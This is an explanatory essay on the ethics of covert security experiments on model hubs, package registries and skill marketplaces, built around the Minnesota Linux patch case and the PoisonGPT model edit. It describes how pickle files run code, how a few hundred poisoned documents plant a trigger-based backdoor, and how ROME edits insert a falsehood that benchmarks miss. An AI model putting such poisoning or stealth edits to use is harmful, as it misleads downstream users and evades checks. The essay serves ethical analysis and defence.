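# Unannounced security experiments on shared AI platforms: ethics and disclosure

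## What these experiments are and how security flaws are normally reported

An unannounced security experiment is a test that researchers run on a live public platform without telling its operator or users beforehand. On AI platforms, the researcher usually starts by publishing a planted artefact. This is a model, a dataset, a software package or a set of instructions for an AI agent, into which the researcher has built something harmful or a harmless substitute. The researcher then watches whether the platform blocks the upload, whether anybody complains and how many people download it. Security researchers have long tested defences by attacking them, and they have settled customs for reporting the weaknesses they find. Those customs developed for flaws that already existed in someone else's product, not for dangers that the researchers created themselves.

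### Where people publish models, packages and skills

Most programmers build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that they download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) describes model hubs as an imitation of these registries. Users of a hub mainly download a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, along with a description of its architecture, some documentation and often code.

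The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face. Jiang and colleagues counted over 60,000 models there, fifty times as many as on the next largest hub. Hugging Face now reports more than two million models and 1.5 million datasets. People use other people's models because training their own is expensive. Of the twelve practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed, three said they lacked the computing power to do so. Most of the twelve took a published model and trained it further on their own data. A flaw in a published model can therefore pass into the models that others build on it.

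Skill marketplaces are newer. An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks on a computer, for instance by reading files and running commands, and a skill equips it for a particular job. The Agent Skills website documents a format in which a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The AI company Anthropic devised the format and made it an open standard in December 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. People exchange skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the agent software OpenClaw. Model hubs, package registries and skill marketplaces together make up shared AI infrastructure, the public services from which many people download what strangers have uploaded.

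Almost anyone can publish on shared AI platforms, and the operators want it that way. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, users need an account to share a model on the Hub, and the company encourages everyone who trains a model to upload it because this saves others time and computing power. ClawHub is also open by default, though OpenClaw requires publishers to have a GitHub account of a minimum age and relies on automated checks, user reports and moderators to catch unacceptable content. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, note that users add thousands of models to Hugging Face and similar platforms every day, which makes manual review impractical.

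Existing checks are uneven. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Hugging Face uses an antivirus program, its own scanner and two outside scanning services, while Kaggle does not publicly document any malware scanning of user uploads. Most of the hubs and software frameworks in the comparison only partly addressed the risk, often leaving it to the person who downloads.

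### Files that run code and data that teach bad behaviour

A planted artefact can do harm in two ways. One is by running code as soon as someone loads the file. Python's pickle format, the default for saving weights in the machine-learning library PyTorch, allows this. A pickle file consists of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the stored data, and the file's author can add instructions that do something unrelated.

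Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives the example of a file that holds a short message for a friend. When the friend loads the file, the message arrives intact, but a taunt appears on the screen first because the sender added an instruction to print it. That instruction is an inert payload, meaning a test payload that does no damage. An attacker would put a damaging command in the same place. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research on malicious models of this type in circulation, which attackers had used to steal login credentials and take remote control of victims' machines.

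Besides pickle files, models can also run code on a user's machine through custom Python files. Some models have an unusual architecture and work only with Python code that their authors supply. A user who agrees to trust that code gives it the same powers as any other program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms.

Scanners offer only partial protection. Hugging Face lists the outside functions each pickle file calls and highlights the suspicious ones, but warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are still responsible for checking files. Formats advertised as safer have also had vulnerabilities. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown ones in loading mechanisms that their makers promoted as secure, each of which let an attacker run code.

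The other danger, a poisoned dataset, needs no code. It is training data that someone has altered so that a model trained on it learns something its user did not intend. Often this is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned data it takes to create one. They took the openings of ordinary documents, added a keyword, and followed it with random text. Models trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish when a prompt contained the keyword and wrote normally otherwise.

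In that experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Anthropic leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour than gibberish. The team trained all 72 models itself, so the test exposed no outsiders to the poison.

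Hostile code and poisoned data pose different risks in an experiment on a public platform. Hostile code acts as soon as a machine loads it, whereas poisoned data acts only after someone trains a model on it, perhaps months later and in a product whose users have never heard of the dataset. A scanner that looks for code will not detect the poison. Experimenters also cannot make the poison entirely inert, because if it works, some model learns the behavior it teaches, so the most they can do is choose a behavior of little consequence. Deleting the dataset does not remove mirrors of it, new datasets derived from it, or models already trained on it.

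Poisoned weights raise much the same problem, since a user can download a model that contains a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such backdoors still worked after the user trained the model further. Agent skills fit the division less neatly because they combine scripts, which are code, with instructions in plain language. An agent that follows a bad instruction can do harm with whatever access its user has granted, even though the model's weights have not changed.

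### How researchers report a flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone bypass a product's security. Announcing one before a fix exists helps attackers, but keeping quiet leaves users unaware of the risk. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after the fix or an agreed deadline. One standard description is *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long passed reports between researchers and software makers. CERT/CC acknowledges that no formula minimises harm in every case.

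The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, the researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests that vendors acknowledge a report within two to three business days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

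The vendor then checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is and prepares a fix. CISA advises the vendor to share the fix with the researcher for testing. A public notice follows, describing the flaw and the steps users should take. The fix protects only users who install it, and many of them will first hear of the problem from the notice.

The vendor and the researcher normally keep a flaw secret between its report and its publication, a period known as an embargo. They negotiate its length, and a deadline prevents a vendor that doesn't respond from delaying publication indefinitely. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the reporter to publish at the same time. Longer secrecy is not always safer. CISA points out that a malicious actor may discover the same flaw independently, and that a leak becomes more likely as more people take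 part.

CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about what I now know, and who else needs to know what, and when? It ends when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to be told.

### Finding a danger and creating one

In CERT/CC's account, disclosure begins when someone finds a vulnerability. The flaw exists whether or not the researcher looks for it, and usually only the vendor can fix it. An embargo makes sense in that situation because it gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, and because the researcher cannot remove the danger and controls little beyond what to disclose and when.

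Most of this changes with a planted artefact. It endangered nobody until the researcher uploaded it, and the researcher can take it down at any time without waiting for someone else to write a patch. Each further day online is therefore the researcher's decision. The usual argument for a long embargo, that repairs are slow, does not apply to the artefact itself. Taking it down stops new downloads from the original page but does not remove downstream copies.

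A single experiment may involve both situations, which complicates the dispute. Suppose a hub's checks let a poisoned dataset through. The gap in the checks existed before the experiment, real attackers could use it, and the hub may need months to close it. That gap is a found flaw, and the researcher can report it in the usual way, under an embargo if necessary. But the dataset does not have to stay public in the meantime, since the researcher can send the hub a copy privately.

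A researcher who leaves the artefact up needs a further reason. The experiment might measure how long the artefact goes unnoticed or how many people take it, and an operator who knew about the test would look for the artefact, which would distort the measurement. This explains why the researcher wants secrecy, but whether strangers should bear the resulting risk is a separate question.

### Consent and the difference from an attack

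A security test can be proper even if it comes as a surprise. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's consent and within limits agreed in advance, though the owner's staff may well not know the date.

A company can extend similar permission to people it has never met. CISA recommends that vendors publish a policy that states which systems outsiders may test and how, and that promises to treat good-faith research under the policy as authorised. The agency wants the scope to be as wide as possible so that tests can resemble real attacks, and it wants researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm it. It lists introducing malware and changing the system among the activities a policy may forbid. Planting a harmful artefact would probably conflict with such a policy, although much depends on its wording and on each platform's own rules.

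The platform's consent also has limits. A hub can agree to a test of its scanners, but it cannot consent on behalf of a student who downloads the file to a university computer. Even where anyone may upload a model, that permission does not extend to experimenting on the people who download it.

A real attacker wants money, data or control and tries to stay hidden, while a researcher running an unannounced experiment wants a result and intends to remove the artefact and explain it. The person who downloads the file cannot see these differences at the time, and a security team that finds it has to respond as it would to an attack and spend as many hours doing so. If the artefact contains a working backdoor, a third party who learns the trigger can use it, whatever the researcher intended.

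### Who was exposed, what was learned, and who was told when

The first step in judging an unannounced experiment is to establish its exposure, meaning how many times outsiders downloaded or ran the material between its publication and removal. The number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of executions. A download counter does not show how many people opened a file or trained a model on it. A payload that sends a single request to the researcher's server can count executions, but only by running code on strangers' machines without their agreement.

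An experiment teaches little if it only shows that one more file can get through, because platforms already acknowledge in their documentation that nearly anyone can upload, and Hugging Face acknowledges that its scanner can miss things. A more useful experiment shows which check failed, how long the artefact went unnoticed, or whether people ran it. Even then, a private test might have produced the same finding.

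The last thing to establish is who was told, and when. The platform, the people who downloaded the artefact and the public may each hear of it at different times, or not at all. A platform operator who first learns of the artefact from a published paper had no chance to remove it or warn anyone before then. A user who never hears of it may keep relying on a model trained on poisoned data.

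## The University of Minnesota's deliberately flawed Linux patches, 2020–2021

The case that most shaped later norms involved ordinary software. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on a large share of the world's servers and, through Android, on most smartphones.

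Anyone may propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, by emailing it to a public mailing list. Maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of the kernel, read the patch, ask for corrections and decide whether to merge it into the official code, where it becomes a commit. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

### Five patches under two false names

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu (2020) explained in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that some code contains an "immature vulnerability", a weakness that is harmless because one necessary condition is missing. A patch that repairs a small bug elsewhere can supply that condition. The reviewer sees a real bug and a plausible repair, and may not notice that the repair makes the weakness harmful. Wu and Lu called such patches "hypocrite commits".

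Much of the researchers' project needed no live test. They collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, and analysed why reviewers had found the bugs hard to catch. The experiment was meant to show that an attacker could introduce such bugs on purpose.

Wu and Lu described the experiment's safeguards. They found three real minor bugs and wrote three faulty fixes, each under five lines long, along with three correct ones. They would email a faulty fix and, if a maintainer replied that it looked good, immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and offer the correct version. According to Wu and Lu, maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would not proceed, and no faulty patch became a commit in any branch of Linux.

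The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, gave a different account. Its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) traces five patches sent under two invented identities.

| Sent in 2020 | Name used | The patch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | An ordinary fix, outside the experiment | Maintainers ignored it because they had learned that the name was false |
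| 9 August | James Bond | A copy of an earlier bad patch | Maintainers quickly rejected it |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Intended to be flawed, but valid | The maintainer accepted it |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Flawed | A reviewer caught the error and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored |
| 21 August | James Bond | Flawed | The maintainer caught the error, and the sender admitted it and apologised |

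The researchers said the ordinary fix carried a false name because its author had already set up a computer for the experiment. The Advisory Board found support for this explanation in another of the group's papers, which lists the same bug. So there were five patches, of which four belonged to the experiment and three contained the intended flaws. Accounts give different totals depending on which patches they count.

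The Advisory Board's record is hard to reconcile with the safeguards that Wu and Lu described. Reviewers spotted the three flawed patches themselves, so nobody had to be persuaded not to apply them. The plan called for a correct version of the flawed patch of 20 August, but after a reviewer suggested corrections, the sender submitted nothing further in that part of the code. Maintainers accepted one patch, which entered the kernel's repository. Its authors had meant it to be flawed, but they misunderstood that part of the kernel and wrote a valid change. They asked about it after the maintainer had accepted it and were told that it was fine. The patch was harmless because of their mistake and owed little to their procedure for withdrawing flawed code.

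The Advisory Board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended. No deliberately planted flaw reached the kernel, but three patches are too few to measure how well review works. If reviewers missed half of all such patches, they would still catch three out of three about one time in eight. The experiment therefore provided little evidence for either the researchers' warning or the maintainers' confidence.

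Wu and Lu argued that exposing weaknesses leads to repairs. They pointed to 2013 work in which Lu and colleagues showed that malicious apps could pass Apple's review, after which Apple strengthened its system. The Linux case offered less to discover because, by Wu and Lu's own account, kernel developers said they already knew a patch could introduce bugs, deliberately or otherwise.

### From the first complaints to the ban

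The paper drew criticism in November 2020, when Lu posted its abstract on Twitter. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, had already accepted it. On 1 December the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis and others sent the conference's chairs a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They objected that the Minnesota researchers appeared to have experimented on open-source developers.

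Wu and Lu had not consulted the university's ethics board before sending the patches. They said they had not thought of the work as human research, and that they approached the board after critics of the abstract advised them to. The board determined that the study was not human research and issued a formal letter of exemption, apparently in December 2020. The experiment had already been run by then, so the board could no longer change its design or require anyone's consent. David Wheeler (2021), writing on a security mailing list, called running the experiment before consulting the board a serious breach.

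The group sent nothing for seven months, until one of its members submitted a new batch of patches on 6 April 2021. The university later described these as good-faith work from a separate project, though "superfluous" and of poor quality. Kernel developers had no way of knowing that, and many suspected another test. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked the group to stop. The sender replied that the patches were unrelated to the earlier research. Kroah-Hartman answered that the community did not appreciate "being experimented on" and told maintainers to reject everything from the university.

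The next day he began reverting, or undoing, the university's past contributions until someone could check them again. In a statement that Marcus Meissner (2021) copied to the same security list, the computer science department's leaders said they had learned the details of the research only that day. The ethics board had exempted the study about four months earlier.

### What the re-review cost

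Developers re-examined 435 commits and found 349 correct. Another 39 needed to be reverted or replaced, and other developers had already fixed 25. Twelve no longer mattered because the code they changed was gone, nine predated the research group, and the author of one asked for its removal.

The re-review found more than 60 flawed commits that had passed ordinary review, and the university maintained that its researchers had written all of them in good faith. These mistakes are better evidence of the limits of review than the planted patches were, and nobody had to deceive a maintainer to obtain it. Wu and Lu's collection of 138 earlier patches provided similar evidence.

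The burden fell mainly on reviewers. The Advisory Board thanked around 80 developers for helping with the re-review. It also singled out the patch for which a reviewer had suggested corrections. The reviewer took the sender for a beginner and spent time teaching someone who already knew the patch was wrong. The Board described reviewers' and maintainers' time as the community's resource "in shortest supply" and said that it was especially hurtful for an educational institution to waste a teacher's effort.

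Wu and Lu had admitted in December that they had wasted maintainers' time. They had considered the problem beforehand but found no better solution, so they kept the patches short. But the harm went beyond the time spent reviewing them. Once maintainers knew that someone at the university had sent flawed code under false names, they had reason to doubt hundreds of patches sent in good faith, as well as newcomers who wrote from ordinary email accounts.

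People can reasonably disagree about how much of that later work the researchers should answer for. Kroah-Hartman chose to revert everything after mistaking clumsy patches for hostile ones. On 22 April, Kees Cook (2021) reported for the Advisory Board that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith. Yet a message sent with further reverts on 29 April still described the university's commits as bad-faith tests. Pavel Machek (2021), another kernel developer, pointed out that there had been deception in 2020 but none in 2021, and asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology too. In a follow-up, he quoted a concession that the message's wording was "sub-optimal". Still, the researchers chose to use false identities, and an audit was a foreseeable response once these were discovered.

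The group published an open letter of apology on 24 April. Kroah-Hartman replied, as It's FOSS reported, that the Linux Foundation had already sent the university a list of what it had to do to regain trust. Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper. They wrote that they should have approached community leaders first, and that it was wrong to use reviewers' effort without their knowledge or permission. They added that they did not want to benefit from an improper study or for it to serve as a model for others.

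Maintainers did not learn exactly which patches belonged to the experiment until late April, about eight months after receiving them. Wu and Lu had said they used an unconnected email account partly to stop anyone from finding and embarrassing the reviewers. The university asked the participants in the email threads about the patches for consent before it published the details on 27 April. By then, kernel developers had found the threads on their own.

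The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the Advisory Board's findings and added one email address the review had missed. It also stated that the group had not tested any other open-source project in this way. Cook accepted the apology and thanked the researchers for their earlier bug fixes. Later in May, Kroah-Hartman submitted the remaining reverts and corrections for Linux 5.13, according to Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches*.

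### The kernel's rules for researchers

The Advisory Board had promised to work with researchers on a statement of good practice. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now fill that role. Under these guidelines, anyone may study source code, public commits and posts to public mailing lists, subject to ordinary research ethics. Researchers who want to study developers' behaviour must first fully disclose the research to each developer involved and get their explicit agreement.

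Patches need their own rule because sending one is both a contribution and an interaction with a person. Developers who invite patches have agreed to receive contributions made in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones or misleading statements. According to the guidelines, such tests waste time and effort, lower morale, reduce trust in the contributor and the contributor's institution, and put the software's users at risk. Reduced trust also makes reviewers less willing to offer constructive feedback.

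The community asks researchers who send patches to explain how they found the problem, which tools they used and how they tested the fix. It asks first-time contributors to have someone else check the patch privately before they send it. It also asks researchers to share preliminary findings before publication, especially findings about security.

The kernel guidelines require agreement from the individual developers and make no exception for a test that project leaders have approved. Taken literally, this makes a realistic surprise test almost impossible, since a reviewer who knows that a flawed patch is coming will read more carefully. An employer, by contrast, can authorise a penetration test without warning its staff.

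### What developers and researchers thought

*We do not appreciate being experimented on* (Feitelson, 2021) provides evidence on whether developers in general wanted so strict a rule. About six months after the ban, Dror Feitelson surveyed 168 open-source developers and 56 researchers. He invited 2,000 active developers from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and 151 researchers. About 9% of the developers and nearly 30% of the researchers replied. He then moved a few respondents from the developer group to the researcher group based on how they described themselves.

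Hardly any respondents thought the study had been acceptable, and most thought the ban was justified. Nearly all the others thought the ban somewhat exaggerated, and only a handful thought it wrong. Developers most often chose the risk of distributing buggy code as the worst offence, while researchers most often chose the waste of maintainers' time.

Respondents generally accepted research that analyzes public code, and Feitelson found no problem with sending valid fixes to see how a project handles them. But respondents strongly opposed sending a buggy patch to see whether anyone would catch it. When the bug affected security, many rated the experiment "criminal", the lowest point on a seven-point scale.

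They disagreed more over whether anyone could run such a test ethically. Many researchers and a fair number of developers would accept it only with the informed consent of the people tested, even if that made the result less reliable. Many developers would accept clearance from project leaders, without asking the maintainers who would review the patches. One suggested agreeing on the scope in advance with a project's security maintainers, as penetration testers do. Others thought researchers could get the same results by other means, or should pay for the time they took up.

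Feitelson recommended both clearance from leaders and informed consent, which is close to the kernel community's rule. His respondents were more open to surprise tests than either he or the kernel community was.

The sample probably leans towards people with strong views. Someone who resented the Minnesota study had more reason to answer than someone who had never heard of it, and Feitelson acknowledged this. He found similar results when he analysed only half the responses, but adding more volunteers of the same kind would not remove the bias. The survey is better evidence of which practices developers object to than of how many developers object.

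### A process made of people

Wu and Lu's main defence was that they had studied the patching process, not individual behaviour. They said they had collected no personal information, addressed their emails to the community and blamed no maintainer. Some of this is true and counts in their favour, since a study that ranked named reviewers by how easily they were fooled would have been worse.

But the process they tested consisted of people reading emails and making decisions. Feitelson pointed out that a community is made up of individuals, and that the researchers interacted with some of them and learned how they behaved. That kind of interaction largely determines whether US rules on human research apply. Wu and Lu also took steps to hide the reviewers' identities because approving a faulty patch could embarrass them. That precaution makes sense only if the experiment revealed something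 about particular people.

The defence that the paper studied the reviewing process rather than the reviewers also concerns only what the researchers wanted to learn. It doesn't change the effect on the reviewer who tried to teach a beginner who didn't exist, and who lost the same amount of time either way.

Readers argued about the experiment's ethics in the comments beneath *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a notice on the Linux news site LWN. One of the four researchers who had first complained to the conference wrote that any harm caused without consent, including wasted time, makes an experiment unethical. Another reader thought it absurd to put a bad patch in the same category as medical experiments, and compared it with the fake phishing emails his employer sends to test staff. Someone replied that a senior manager approves those emails and that employees accept such monitoring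 as part of their job; nobody with authority over the kernel had approved the Minnesota test.

The comparison with phishing shows that the harm was modest, and the critics' references to the Nuremberg Code, which was written for medical experiments, were out of proportion. But the comparison does not make up for the researchers' lack of permission.

The ethics board's exemption also does not settle whether the study was ethical. About 13% of Feitelson's respondents in each group agreed that the study was not human research. Most of the others either thought the board was wrong or found it hard to tell. Hardly anyone approved of the study, so some people evidently accepted the classification and still objected, perhaps because of the danger to Linux users. A board that asks only whether a study involves human subjects may never consider that danger.

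### Effects on later research

Other researchers changed how they approached developers. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites the fallout as a reason for "extreme caution" when recruiting participants. The research team advertised its survey on social media and asked projects for permission to share it, instead of collecting developers' addresses from code repositories.

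*Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) describes a similar effort to be open with the projects it studied, though some project members found the caution unnecessary. It also repeats a harsher version of the Minnesota story, in which researchers kept submitting deliberately flawed code after maintainers told them to stop. The Advisory Board's timeline does not support this version. The researchers submitted the last deliberately flawed patch in August 2020, and maintainers asked them to stop in April 2021, in response to patches that were poor but not intentionally so.

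Covert experiments on developers have continued. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports a field experiment that artificially raised the popularity figures of software on live platforms without users' prior consent. The researchers added stars, which work as public endorsements, to little-known new repositories and inflated download counts for a limited period. They argued that asking for consent first would have made the test unrealistic, and that the potential harms were narrow and brief. They accepted that an ethics board's approval is not sufficient justification, whereas Wu and Lu had relied heavily on a board's decision, but they still treated realism as a reason to proceed without consent.

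### Moderators, volunteers and the missing review stage

AI platforms also have people who do the work of the kernel's reviewers, such as ClawHub's moderators and the users who report unacceptable content. Someone who finds a planted skill may spend an evening working out what it does and warning others, without knowing, like the kernel maintainers, that it is part of an experiment. If the platform later learns that a researcher planted it, staff may feel obliged to check everything else from the same account or institution. The kernel case's distinction between studying artefacts and studying people also applies. A researcher can download and scan thousands of public models without involving anyone, but uploading a harmful one to see who notices makes those people research subjects.

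The main difference between the Linux kernel and model and dataset hubs is when users become exposed. A flawed kernel patch begins as an email and reaches users only after a maintainer accepts it and a version containing it is released, so Wu and Lu could, at least in principle, step in between approval and merging. Hubs generally publish an upload at once, so a stranger may download it before any person has looked at it.

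The balance of harms can therefore differ on an AI platform. An upload checked only by an automatic scanner may avoid the kernel developers' main complaint, that the experiment took up reviewers' time. But if the scanner lets the upload through, the platform's users are exposed without the review stage that protected kernel users.

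## PoisonGPT: an altered language model on Hugging Face, 2023

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security revealed that it had altered a language model to state one falsehood and published it on Hugging Face. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the model, which Mithril called PoisonGPT, answered Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. The original model came from EleutherAI, an open-source AI research lab, and Mithril uploaded its version under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

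PoisonGPT was the first widely reported test of its kind on an AI hub, but an earlier model had also caused a dispute there. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, which he had trained on posts from the message board 4chan and used to post comments on the board. He did not pass the model off as someone else's, but a critic quoted in Fortune (2022) objected that he had neither informed the board's users nor asked for their consent. According to The Gradient, people downloaded the model over 1,400 times before its removal, and several put copies elsewhere.

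### How to change one fact in a model

In *PoisonGPT*, the company's article about the test, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin said they had edited EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B with a published method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Academic researchers had developed ROME to study where language models store facts.

A language model's knowledge is spread through its weights, so no one can correct a fact by editing an entry in a list. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as the Space Needle and Seattle. They ran a model on a sentence about the subject, then ran it again with the subject's name scrambled, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored single pieces of the original calculation to see which ones made the right answer likely again. Much of the effect came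 from the model's middle layers as they processed the end of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues then treated one of those layers as a memory. Its input is a pattern of numbers that represents the subject (the key, *k*), and its output is a pattern that carries what the model associates with the subject (the value, *v*). ROME calculates a new *v* that would make the model predict a different object. It then changes the layer's weights, *W*, so that *Wk* = *v* for the chosen subject, while changing the layer's output for other keys as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time.

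Mithril used the method, which required no training on poisoned data, to make the model name Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The result resembled a backdoor, except that the trigger was a question any pupil might ask.

### Why a hate-speech benchmark did not reveal the edit

Huynh and Hardouin compared the altered model with the original on the ToxiGen benchmark, a standard set of test items. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that a hub screening models with this benchmark would have accepted the altered model if it accepted the original.

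They were right, but ToxiGen does not test knowledge of facts such as the moon landing. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful and half harmless, and is meant to help software recognise hate speech that contains no slurs. Changing what a model associates with the moon landing should barely affect its score. The tiny difference is evidence that the edit did no broad damage, but not that the falsehood was hard to find, since a single question about the moon landing would have exposed it.

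The harder problem is that a tester does not know which question to ask, and later research gives better evidence of this. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) tested edited models' general knowledge and reasoning, which is more relevant than testing for toxicity, and found that edits could insert misinformation effectively with little effect on either ability. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) adds that an edit's trigger can be so specific that conventional testing is extremely unlikely to reveal it. Other researchers have worked on defences, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents methods for detecting edited facts.

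Researchers can do all of this on their own computers. Mithril could have run its ToxiGen comparison there too, so the main technical result did not depend on publishing the model.

### A borrowed name and a partial warning

The false name added less to the experiment than it might seem. Mithril registered a similar name rather than breaking into an account, and Huynh and Hardouin described impersonation as an optional step. They acknowledged that it relied on users making a spelling mistake, and that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name.

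Mithril had no way to learn why anyone downloaded the model, so it could not use the name to test whether people confuse one publisher with another. The name also put EleutherAI's reputation at risk. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a loss of trust in the original model's creators among the possible effects. Neither Mithril's article nor the main press report mentions permission from EleutherAI.

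Other researchers have learned more by using false names. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's case records, describes a later test in which a researcher created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, which gave the researcher access to any models they uploaded. The test showed that people believed the impersonation, but the researcher had to deceive employees at work to show it.

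A less intrusive design is possible. According to MITRE, researchers noticed that ChatGPT recommended a software package that did not exist. They registered the name on PyPI and uploaded an empty package, so anyone who followed the recommendation got nothing harmful. They tracked more than 30,000 downloads.

According to the main press report, Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), Mithril warned visitors to its page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The warning did not mention that Mithril had rigged the model to give a false answer.

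A visitor could therefore have taken the model for an unofficial but faithful copy. Also, only people who opened the page would have seen the warning. Programmers can load a model by typing its name into their code, as Huynh and Hardouin did in their own example, and someone who mistyped the name there might never have opened the page.

The warning also made the test less realistic, because a real impostor would not admit to being one. Mithril disclosed enough to distort any measurement of how many people the name fooled, but too little for users to protect themselves. It could have given a full warning and lost little, since the benchmark comparison did not depend on deceiving anyone.

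### The downloads and who was told

Vice reported that people had downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, said he was "pretty sure" that those who downloaded it knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He thought it unlikely that anyone had used the model in a product or left out the "h" by accident.

The article's instructions for repeating the ToxiGen comparison pointed to the misspelled repository, so readers who followed them would have added to the download count. This supports Huynh's account, but he offered no evidence about who the downloaders were, and Vice did not separate downloads before the article from those after it. Even if he was wrong about the downloaders, the exposure was small, and the model's planted error concerned one famous fact that is easy to check.

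Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face several times before the upload but had not mentioned the plan. Huynh told Vice that the model was "mostly an educational example with little impact". He said it was not very powerful and matched the original except on the moon landing.

This explains why the experiment probably did little harm, but not why Mithril needed to keep it from Hugging Face. Wu and Lu could at least argue that warning the Linux reviewers would have changed how they read the patches. But Mithril was not measuring anyone's vigilance, so telling Hugging Face privately would not have affected its reported results.

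Huynh conceded that more coordination on the article's release could have been useful "to properly market our findings". He promised to work more closely with Hugging Face so that future releases would fit its "communication expectations". Both remarks concern publicity rather than the decision to upload the model or the people who might have relied on it.

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the hub's content policy. She agreed with Mithril that users need to know where models and data come from. But she said Mithril's framing served its goals as an advertisement, and that the company had really demonstrated how little outsiders can learn about training data.

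Tousignant also said that Hugging Face's procedures already helped limit the reach of such an event, but conceded, with good reason, that existing methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. The claim about limited reach is harder to assess, because Mithril exposed its own model and Hugging Face had an obvious interest in reassuring its users.

### No measure of how long detection would take

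Huynh and Hardouin later added a note to their article saying that Hugging Face had disabled the repository because Mithril had publicly admitted the model was malicious. MITRE's record gives the same order of events. Hugging Face was responding to that admission, so the case does not show how quickly its staff or users would have found the model themselves. Mithril's article does not give the upload date, so readers cannot work out how long the model was online before the announcement.

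The model did not defeat a safety check at the hub. Huynh and Hardouin only imagined that Hugging Face tested models on benchmarks before accepting them. Malware scanners would not have caught the edit, since it added no code. The test confirmed that a stranger could publish an altered model, which was already clear from the hub's open upload policy.

To measure how long detection took, Mithril would have had to record the upload date, keep quiet and wait for a complaint. That would have produced a more useful result but left unsuspecting users exposed to the altered model for longer.

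After the misspelled repository was disabled, the model was still available through the note in Mithril's article, which directed readers to a copy under the company's own name. This copy served the educational purpose without impersonating EleutherAI, and readers who came to it from the article knew what was wrong with it. Mithril could have published only that version from the start.

### The company that sold the remedy

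Mithril's article also advertised AICert, an open-source tool the company was developing to provide cryptographic proof of which dataset and code had produced a model. Huynh and Hardouin invited readers twice, near the beginning and at the end, to join a waiting list.

Mithril's commercial interest does not make its result false. The company declared that interest and published its commands so that others could repeat the comparison. Later research also supports the general claim that an edit can be hard to detect. But the interest does raise doubts about Mithril's choices, because the company picked the benchmark, ran the test, interpreted the result and decided how to present it. An independent researcher might have chosen a test of factual knowledge, or pointed out that ToxiGen was a poor test for detecting a false claim about the moon landing.

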